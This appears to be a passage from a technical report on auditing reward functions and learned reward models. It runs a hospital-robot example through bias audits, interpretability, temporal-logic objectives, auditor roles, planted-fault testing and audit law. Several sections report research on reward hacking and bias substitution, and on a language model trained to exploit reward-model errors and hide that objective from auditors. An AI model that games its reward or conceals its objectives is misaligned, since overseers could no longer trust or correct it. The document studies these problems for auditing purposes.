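Few researchers have pursued this line of research in reinforcement learning. The survey by Saulières covers more than 250 papers on explaining agents. It groups them by whether they explain a policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action, and has no separate category for learned rewards.

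### Distance from a reference reward

EPIC, published by Gleave and colleagues in 2020, measures the distance between two reward functions on a sample of moves, as a number from 0 to 1. It first puts both rewards into a standard form that cancels any safe shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between them across the sampled moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Two rewards that differ only in scale or safe shaping have a distance of 0.

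EPIC works well for comparing learning methods on test problems where the true reward is known. But as Michaud and colleagues point out, people learn a reward from judgements when nobody can write down the right one, so the hospital would have no true reward to compare its learned one against. The trajectory alignment score needs only an expert's ranking of some runs.

Two reward models can both get full marks on a ranking test and still have different effects in training, because a ranking leaves out the size of the gaps between scores. Developers of language models usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and β is 1. Training should raise the better answer's probability to 73%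 if the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other, and to 95% if the reward model scores it 3 points higher.

The hospital could check learned models against each other by training several networks on the same comparisons, from different starting models. Any clips the networks ranked differently would be ones the raters' choices had not settled. Agreement would tell the hospital less, because the networks could share a mistake.

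### Scoring every one-word answer

In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, so they did not have to choose which answers to test. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The result is a complete ranking of one-token answers for each model.

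Two models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. One gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the other to "freedom". Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in examples that raters rejected, so harmlessness training lowered the scores of the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although being common doesn't make a word a better answer.

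The researchers compared the models' rankings with the votes of about 12,500 people on a website that asked which of two things they rank higher. The models' average rank correlation was 0.29 with the voters and 0.55 with each other. The voters ranked "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The voters were not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

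The method is exhaustive only for one-token answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers searched by swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical, and one ended "Cheers friend!" These strings show what the reward model rewards, but a language model in training may never produce them.

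### Audits that look for biases

Language models can now generate the hypotheses and the edits that Michaud and colleagues made by hand. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, describe an audit that needs only the ability to send in text and read off scores:

1. A language model reads answers with their scores and proposes features that seem to raise the score.
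2. Another language model rewrites answers to add or remove one feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides which is better.
4. The search keeps features that raise the score although the judge dislikes them, and tries variations.

A search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major public ranking of reward models, produced 17 candidates. Ten held up on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was that answers to political questions often scored higher with three spaces between the words. The search found this by chance, because one sampled answer contained a typing error. Spelling mistakes and doubled words lowered the score, but the next variation, extra spaces, which few human reviewers would have thought to try, raised it.

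A more worrying bias appeared in questions about made-up events, where adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge chose the version with those details only 16% of the time. Some biases depended on the topic. Lists raised the score for how-to questions but made no difference across a broad mix, so an audit on general questions would have missed that preference. The hospital's model might similarly score night runs differently from day runs.

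In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases they already suspected. They gave the models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and had a language model lengthen the correct ones from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model scored correct answers much higher when they were long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, scored long correct answers lower, sometimes below a short wrong answer. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was blunt than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

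Explanations in words are less reliable than these measurements. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read two answers and state why a reward model scored one higher. They tested each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The stated reasons passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the models. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but an auditor should treat an untested explanation as a guess. The explanations predicted which answer had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time, so a reason can point to the right answer without identifying what raised its score.

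### Looking inside the network

An auditor who has the model's weights can study how it calculates a score. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last internal state, the list of numbers the network has computed for the text so far. Each layer adds to this state, so software can divide a score exactly among the layers.

A component's share of the score is a poor guide to its effect on the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared each component's share with how much the score changed when the component's activity was replaced by its activity on a different answer. In one example, the component with the largest share, 5.6 points, was in the last layer, and replacing its activity barely changed the score. Replacing the activity of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across three examples for each of two reward models, the average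 rank correlation between share and effect was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Six examples are too few for precise figures, but they are enough to rule out treating a component's share as evidence of its influence.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks meant to produce more readable units. They rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, and people or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a reward model. An early write-up of the approach, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, reports that the method did not find all the features that affected the reward.

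The names can also be wrong. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Some features separated the two groups well, but they mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, not how good the reasoning was. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% ended with a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier that counted words could also separate the groups.

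Analysing a reward model's internals can help to repair it. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal states on long answers and on short ones, took the difference between the averages as a "length direction", and removed that component from every state. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order without noticeably harming general accuracy. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

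### Why a repaired model can pass its audit

Confirming that a bias has gone may not reveal that training now exploits another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model on a reward that subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training had shifted to another feature that the reward model overvalued.

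The researchers proved that a successful repair, a bias that has moved elsewhere and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the auditor knows the true value of every answer in the set. This can happen because the trained agent goes on to produce answers outside the set. The researchers reviewed 30 repair methods and found that the published evidence for none of them was enough to tell the three outcomes apart.

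Their remedy is to test the reward under optimization. An auditor can train an agent on the repaired reward or, with less computation, generate many answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. The auditor then checks whether other features, such as confidence or flattery, have shifted along with the one the team repaired. So the hospital can't use the nurse's ten runs to confirm that a repair worked, though the runs can reveal a fault.

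### A search for a planted objective

In these audits, nobody knew in advance what there was to find, so nobody could say what they had missed. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model a known objective before it was audited. They taught it about 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes more highly if they include chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Further training taught the model to hide this objective. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to produce whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

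Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't show how much of the difference came from access and how much from the team.

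The task was easier than a real audit in one way, because the training data included documents that explicitly described the planted errors. Raters who happen to favour confident answers leave no such description. The task also tested a language model with a hidden objective, not a reward model, although the methods overlap.

*Diff Mining* (2026) examined the same planted objective by comparing a model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. The words it flagged included "chocolate", "AI" (the common theme) and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the planted errors. The method gives clues without auditors having to guess the right question, but it needs access to the earlier version of the model.

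### Trees, formulas and rubrics

Some designers learn the objective from people but keep it readable. An auditor of these hybrids would need to check whether the readable text produces the score.

| Form | What a reviewer reads | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree used as the reward | The tree | The tree, if each case follows one branch |
| Decision tree fitted to a network | The tree | The network |
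| Formula learned from examples | The formula | The detectors, the formula and its translation into reward |
| Reward model with named parts | The names | The network, which decides what each name means |
| Rubric with a model as judge | The criteria | The judge |

Suppose the hospital learns a small **decision tree** from the raters' choices. Runs that enter the ward score −1, other runs that deliver a tube score 2, and the rest score 0. A reviewer can read this tree in seconds, but training often uses soft branches, which send part of each case down both sides so that small adjustments can improve the tree. If the ward branch takes 70% of a run that also delivers the tube, the score is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, not the −1 a reader would expect. An auditor should ask whether the developers replaced the soft branches with hard ones before training the agent.

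A decision tree can also summarize an existing reward function. Russell and Santos fitted trees to reward functions to explain them, but Michaud and colleagues object that the original function may have faults that the simplified tree doesn't reproduce. If the tree is accurate enough to trust, the hospital could train the robot on the tree itself, and the objection would no longer apply.

A formula learned from examples governs the reward, though the reward also depends on the detectors and on how the formula is translated into rewards. The learning program can use only the propositions that somebody supplied, and several formulas may fit the same examples.

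**Named parts** are less transparent than they look. ArmoRM, one of the reward models Nadaf studied, gives separate scores on 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the question. A reviewer can see which objective raised a total, but the network still determines what counts as helpful, for example. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model whose score comes directly from autoencoder features, but the features' names are still somebody's interpretation, as the boxed answers showed. An auditor has to check each name against examples, as with the `ward` detector.

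A **rubric** is a written list of criteria that a language model applies as judge. The hospital's might give 5 points for a delivered tube, take away 5 for entering the ward and take away 1 for each patient disturbed. People who know no logic can read and dispute it. How far it controls the score depends on the arrangement:

- If the judge answers one question per criterion and ordinary code adds up the points, the weights in the text apply exactly, and only the answers are uncertain.
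- If the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score, the weights are suggestions. An overall verdict from a vision-language model also worked much worse than separate questions in the robot-arm experiments.
- If developers use the judge's verdicts to train an ordinary reward model, the rubric has the same role as instructions to human raters, and the audit has to start again with the new network.

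An auditor can test a rubric by deleting one criterion and rescoring the same runs. If the scores hardly change on runs that break that criterion, its text is not controlling the judge. The judge may also respond to things that aren't in the rubric, such as length or confidence, which an auditor can detect by scoring edited answers. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues also covers rubric-based rewards, so good results on fixed examples are no guarantee for them either.

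### Set against a logical objective

Learned reward models are harder to read than formulas. They are also harder to check, because software can compare two LTL formulas on every possible run but can only sample a large network's scores. The triple-spacing bias shows that a learned reward model can have a fault that a reviewer wouldn't think to check for, whereas a formula that never mentions spacing can't reward it.

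An auditor can run a formula or reward code on any example, just as they can query a learned model. The learned model's advantage is that it can respond to features that nobody specified. Suppose one robot approaches patients slowly from the front, and another comes up fast from behind and frightens them. If both deliver the tube and stay out of the ward, the hospital's formula gives both runs the same result. A network trained on clips could score the first run higher if the raters noticed the difference and the clips included enough such cases.

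In such a hospital, F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward is the wrong objective. Reviewers could understand it perfectly and still approve a robot that frightens patients. Designers could fix the formula by adding a proposition for frightening someone, but the detector for that proposition would probably be a trained network, and auditing that network would use the methods described here.

How much learned models capture in practice is uncertain. The reward model that scored false details higher had also learned something that nobody had written as a rule, but nobody wanted it. The hospital could test its learned model by showing nurses pairs of runs that the formula scores equally and counting how often the model agrees with their choices. If it agrees on 80 of 100 pairs, it adds information that the formula lacks. If it agrees on only about 50, as it would by guessing, the hospital would be giving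 up readability without gaining information.

Omissions are also easier to spot in the formula than in the network. A nurse who worries about frightened patients can look at the formula's three symbols and see that none of them covers fear. To check the network for the same omission, somebody has to stage or simulate runs that frighten patients and compare the scores.

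## Who can carry out an audit, and how to tell whether it worked

No single profession can judge all five things an audit has to establish. A nurse can see that the hospital's formula leaves out frightened patients, but probably wouldn't notice that a discount of 0.99 favours a route that sometimes ends in the ward. An engineer who notices the discount may not know what frightens patients. The designers come closest to covering all five, but they cannot audit their own work.

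### What each candidate can judge

| Candidate | Can judge | Cannot settle alone | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Why each part is there | Whether they made a mistake | They already have everything |
| Formal methods specialists | Which runs the formula allows, and whether the compiler's theorem covers it | What the hospital wants, and whether the detectors work | Formula, automaton, compiler and its settings |
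| Reinforcement learning engineers | Whether the reward matches the text, whether training used it, and how the agent behaves | What the hospital wants | Detectors, reward code, compiler settings, training logs, trained agent |
| Domain experts, such as nurses or traffic lawyers | Whether the objective ranks runs correctly, and what each symbol should mean | How software computes the reward | Example runs, plain-English definitions, recordings of the agent |
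| Regulators | Whether the records exist and the auditor is independent | Most technical questions, unless they hire specialists | Legal power to demand any of these |
| AI models | Parts of all five, quickly | What people want beyond the written request | The same files, and tools to run them |

Auditors should interview the designers, who know why every term is there. But because designers know what they meant, they can miss errors in their own text. Snook overlooked three errors in a Z specification after writing it and reading it through, and a designer who forgot a G may well reread the formula as if it were there.

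Formal methods specialists had a small advantage at best when they read specifications unaided. Their training probably matters more when they can choose which queries to run in a checking program, or when they read the conditions attached to a compiler's theorem. They can tell the hospital that its formula allows the run {sample}, {lab}, but not whether a nurse would object to it.

Reinforcement learning engineers can calculate whether the settings favour the wrong route, compare the logs with the reward file and test the agent. Even they can't rely on reading alone. Practitioners often picked the worse of two reward functions until they could see how well each one matched an expert's ranking.

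Domain experts can judge borderline cases in an audit without learning any notation. A ward manager can decide whether a robot stopped in the doorway counts as being in the ward, and a traffic lawyer can decide whether a slow roll over the line counts as stopping.

Auditors' access limits what they can conclude. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies the auditing profession's standard to AI developers, under which auditors need a minimum level of access to give "reasonable assurance" and can give only "limited assurance" with less. An auditor who has seen only the formula can report which runs it allows, but not what the agent earned reward for. In the hidden-objective exercise, the only team that failed was also the only one without the weights and training data.

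Wide access also creates risks, because anyone who holds a model's weights could leak them. Logical objectives can reduce this risk because the formula, automaton and settings may fit on a few pages, which a developer can hand over without the weights unless the detectors are themselves networks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out graded levels of assurance for outside audits, also considers the risks to independence when the audited company pays the auditor.

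### Teams of lawyers and programmers

Traffic law is a good test of teams that mix lawyers and engineers, because its rules have an official text and a profession that interprets them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to put such rules into temporal logic. One example is the rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. A natural first attempt is G(red ⇒ F stopped), but a car that runs the light and parks an hour later satisfies it. A lawyer and an engineer could catch this error together, because the lawyer knows that the car must stop before the line and the engineer can see that the formula doesn't require it.

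In one German project, a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 traffic rules for highway driving. According to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), the team first clarified the terms and rules from a legal perspective where possible. They then defined basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of" in a separate layer and wrote the rules using those terms. Finally, they built observers, which are programs that check a run against a rule, and applied them to simulated traffic. To do this, they had to match each legal term to something the simulator could measure.

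This order lets lawyers settle vague words before a programmer has to guess what they mean. It also separates the meaning of the symbols from the logic of the rules, so different people can check each. The project shows that this division of labour is practical, but the number of finished rules is not evidence that they are correct.

Catala is a programming language for turning statutes into software, such as programs that calculate taxes or benefits. Its creators interviewed lawyers and programmers in a large French administration (*Catala*, 2021). Officially, the lawyers wrote a detailed specification and the programmers turned it into code. In practice, the specification was often ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

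In Catala, each passage of law sits next to the code that implements it, and a lawyer and a programmer go through the two together. The lawyer reviews the code but doesn't write it. When they run a test case, the interpreter shows which passage of the statute produced each value. A nurse could review the hospital's objective in the same way if each clause of the formula sat next to the sentence of the request it came from.

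Catala's creators tested whether lawyers could do this review. Eighteen law students with no programming experience spent 10 minutes reading the Catala version of a section of American tax law, answered some questions, discussed the code with the creators for 15 minutes and answered again. One question asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law specified and nothing more. The code did not, because the creators had replaced a ≤ with a ≥.

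In the second round, seven students answered yes, and two of those seven had spotted the bug. The creators found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. For an audit, though, it means five people approved a faulty program without spotting the bug. The study was small and informal, and the students were French and didn't know the American law. More of the students' answers were positive after the discussion, so an explanation from the people who wrote a specification can raise reviewers' confidence without necessarily helping them find faults.

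The Catala team also checked the translation from the text to the program that runs, which is the compiler's job in a logical objective. They used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the most delicate stage of the translation preserves meaning. While writing the proof, they found that the theorem they first intended to prove was false, so they proved a different one. The compiler people use is separate from the version in the proof, and the team compared the two, about 100 lines each, by reading them side by side. Auditors of a reward compiler should likewise ask whether its proof covers the code that ran.

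### AI models as translators and reviewers

AI models already write many formulas from English, and recent tests measure how often those formulas are wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two large models translated three sets of instructions into LTL. A program checked whether each formula agreed with a reference formula on every possible run.

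| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 678 robot commands about numbered places and objects | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested rules about five colours | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| 599 reworded commands for a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% |

These figures come from one run of each model, but the differences between the rows are large, and nesting is probably the main reason. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. A short request may therefore be hard to translate.

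Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that can only output well-formed formulas. Its error rates on the three sets still ranged from 5% to 34%, so a formula that passes a syntax check may well have the wrong meaning.

Repeated attempts help much more with some requirements than with others. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, the average first-try success rate of six models ranged from 17% to 100% across 15 requirements. When a model needed only one correct formula in five tries, the average rose from 63% to 100% on one requirement, but only from 17% to 33% on the hardest. Even when one of the five formulas is correct, someone still has to work out which one.

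A program can catch some of the errors that older models made. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o and similar models failed mostly by using proposition names that didn't match the ones supplied, or by inventing new ones. Comparing a formula's symbols with the list of detectors exposes both errors. Other errors take a careful reader to find. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly, and one of its errors was to treat "unless" as a simple "not" instead of "until a condition occurs".

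Models can also review formulas. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one model translated each formula back into English and another judged how well the translation matched the original instruction. This review rated a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one 63% of the time for STL and 87% of the time for SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

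A second check was to translate each instruction five times and see whether the results agreed. The STL formula was wrong 78% of the time when they disagreed, and still wrong 37.5% of the time when all five agreed. Combining the two checks raised the figures to 71% for STL and 92% for SpaTiaL. Asking the judge in three different ways and averaging the answers hardly helped, which suggests the judgements shared the same mistakes.

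Wang and colleagues then used the combined score to decide which formulas to accept, allowing accepted wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions. The translator, GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in its prompt, got about 47% of the STL instructions wrong. Under the limit, the system accepted 35% of the formulas. Accepting formulas at random could have reached about 21%, and a perfect reviewer about 63%. Because the limit is a share of all instructions, as many as 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

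Some of the errors may come from the test itself, in which 114 instructions have conflicting reference formulas. A nurse could say which reading was right, but a model can't determine that from the instruction alone.

Translating the formula back into English would probably not expose the dropped tube, because F(sample ∧ F lab) becomes "collect a sample and then be in the laboratory", which sounds like the request. An AI reviewer may be more useful if it proposes runs that the formula allows and asks a nurse whether each one deserves the reward.

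### Auditing the objective and auditing the agent

Auditing the trained agent answers a different question from auditing its objective. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The eight networks for each task learned from the same reward and differed only in their random starting points. Liu recorded their behaviour and converted it into rules of the form "in this kind of situation, take this action".

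Although pairs of networks shared 56% of their combined rules, they chose the same action in fresh situations only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. The readable rules were also a poor substitute for the networks. On the pole task, a policy that combined the rules of all eight networks scored about 206 points, while four of the networks reached the maximum of 500.

Liu treats auditability as six separate properties, including whether the record of a run is intact, how many situations the rules cover and whether two policies act alike. Passing a test for one property was no evidence of passing a test for another. For example, replaying a recorded run can confirm that the same actions produce the same results, but not that the person who kept the record was honest.

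These were small networks on simple tasks, but the distinction also matters for the hospital. If it trains eight robots on one reward, a single audit of the objective covers all of them and stays valid until the text, detectors or settings change. An audit of one robot's behaviour covers only that robot, and the hospital has to repeat it after any retraining. Neither audit can replace the other. A robot may stay out of the ward in tests because it learned from a sound objective, or only because its shortest route goes another way.

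### Measuring an audit with planted faults

If an audit finds nothing wrong, the objective may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. The hospital can tell which by testing the auditor on objectives whose faults it already knows.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 objectives, 10 of them faulty, and approves 90% of them regardless of content. On average, the reviewer approves 81 of the 90 sound objectives and nine of the 10 faulty ones. That gives 81 + 1 = 82 correct verdicts, or 82% accuracy, but the reviewer catches only one of the 10 faulty objectives.

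| Reviewer | Faults caught, of 10 | Sound objectives rejected, of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Approves 90% regardless | 1 | 9 | 82% |
| Looks for bad runs | 8 | 18 | 80% |

The reviewer who looks for bad runs is the most useful despite having the lowest accuracy, catching 80% of faults and wrongly rejecting 20% of sound objectives. The reviewer who approves 90% of objectives regardless catches 10% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound objectives. These two rates are equal because the verdicts don't depend on the objective. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejects everything catches every fault but also rejects every sound objective.

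How many wrong rejections are acceptable depends on how bad they are compared with missed faults. Approving everything lets 10 faults through. The third reviewer lets only 2 through, catching 8 more, but wrongly rejects 18 sound objectives. This is better if a missed fault is more than 2.25 times (18/8) as bad as a wrong rejection.

The hospital should plant faults at each of the five points an audit covers:

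- **Ranking of runs:** the formula that rewards a robot with an empty tray.
- **Meaning of symbols:** a `sample` detector that also responds to a spanner.
- **Reward paid:** a discount that makes the risky route worth more than the safe one.
- **Reward used in training:** logs that show an older reward file for the last third of training.
- **Behaviour of the agent:** a policy that avoids the ward only while its doors are shut.

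Each planted fault must change the result on at least one run or record that the hospital can point to. Several people should check the objectives that are meant to be sound, because otherwise a good reviewer may lose marks for finding a real fault that nobody planted. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer names the fault or describes a run that shows it. Reviewers shouldn't know how many faults to expect, since people search harder when they know there is something to find.

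Ten faults are too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If the reviewer catches eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to 66% to 90%. Invented faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so the set should include some real faults found in earlier audits.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults remain. If an auditor catches eight of ten planted faults and finds four real ones, there were probably about five real faults, provided the two kinds are equally hard to spot.

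### An experiment that would compare the three forms

Researchers have not yet compared reviewers who see the same objective as a formula, as reward code or as a learned reward model. They could do so by planting faults for the reviewers to find, building on the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, in which every case had a known answer.

1. **Tasks.** Choose eight small tasks like the hospital robot's, each in a simulator. For each one, write a plain-English brief and ask domain experts to rank a dozen runs.
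2. **Packages.** Put everything that determines the reward into each package. The formula comes with its detectors, compiler settings, discount and shaping, and the reward code with its detectors, discount and episode limit. The reward model comes with its comparisons, the raters' instructions, its weights and a way to score runs. Before planting anything, check that all three rank the experts' runs in the same order.
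3. **Faults.** Plant the same fault in all three. In the formula and the code, this takes a small edit. For the reward model, generate comparisons from a simulated rater who makes the mistake, train the network on them and confirm that it now prefers the bad run. Discard any network that didn't learn the fault, and record any other faults it picked up.
4. **Reviewers.** Group volunteers by background, such as formal methods, reinforcement learning, nursing or none of these, and assign people within each group to the three forms at random. Give everyone equal training and equal time per objective.
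5. **Tools.** Let half the reviewers of each form only read. Give the others the tools that suit their form: a program that finds runs on which two formulas differ, a constraint solver and random tests for code, and a way to score edited runs for the reward model.
6. **Scoring.** Record faults caught, sound objectives rejected, time taken and which of the five points each missed fault belonged to.

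The study would have six groups: three forms of objective, each with and without tools. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 70% of faults, it would need about 90 verdicts on faulty objectives in each group. If each reviewer judged eight objectives, three of them faulty, the study would need 30 reviewers per group, or 180 in total. In practice it would need somewhat more reviewers, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference of only 10 percentage points would take almost 400 verdicts on faulty objectives per group.

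Text length could distort the comparison, because a one-line formula is quicker to read than ten lines of code. An extra group could read the short `satisfied` function, which expresses the formula's rule in Python. If that group did as well as the formula readers, any advantage would not come from logical notation itself. AI models could take the same test at little extra cost, so that their error rates could be compared directly with people's.

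### What legally required audits cover

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the act with the laws in California and New York, which don't require independent audits.

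The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, follows it and has issued the required reports on its models. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It does not have to describe rewards or training objectives. The act mentions "reinforcement learning" only in its definition of how much computing power a model used.

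The auditor might still be able to examine a reward indirectly. Auditors must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, although the developer may insist that they read them on its premises and take no notes. An auditor could ask for evidence of reward checks if the developer's own framework promised to check its rewards for loopholes, but would have little basis for asking if the framework didn't mention rewards. The act requires the audit report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether that information included any rewards. The act wouldn't cover the hospital's robot.

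*Annex IV* of the EU's AI Act lists the documents that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare, including a description of "what the system is designed to optimise for". *Annex XI* (2024) requires the same description from providers of general-purpose models. Neither annex mentions reward code, discounts or shaping, so a provider might try to comply with a single sentence about safe and prompt delivery.

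Some high-risk systems also go to an outside assessor, called a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* allows the assessor to demand more evidence or run its own tests. Where relevant, the assessor may have full access to the training data, which would probably include the comparisons behind a learned reward model. It may examine the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means. The assessor would have to request a formula or reward program as further evidence, because neither is a data set.

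According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not take effect until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A hospital that wants its robot's objective audited before then will have to write the audit and the auditor's access into its own contract.
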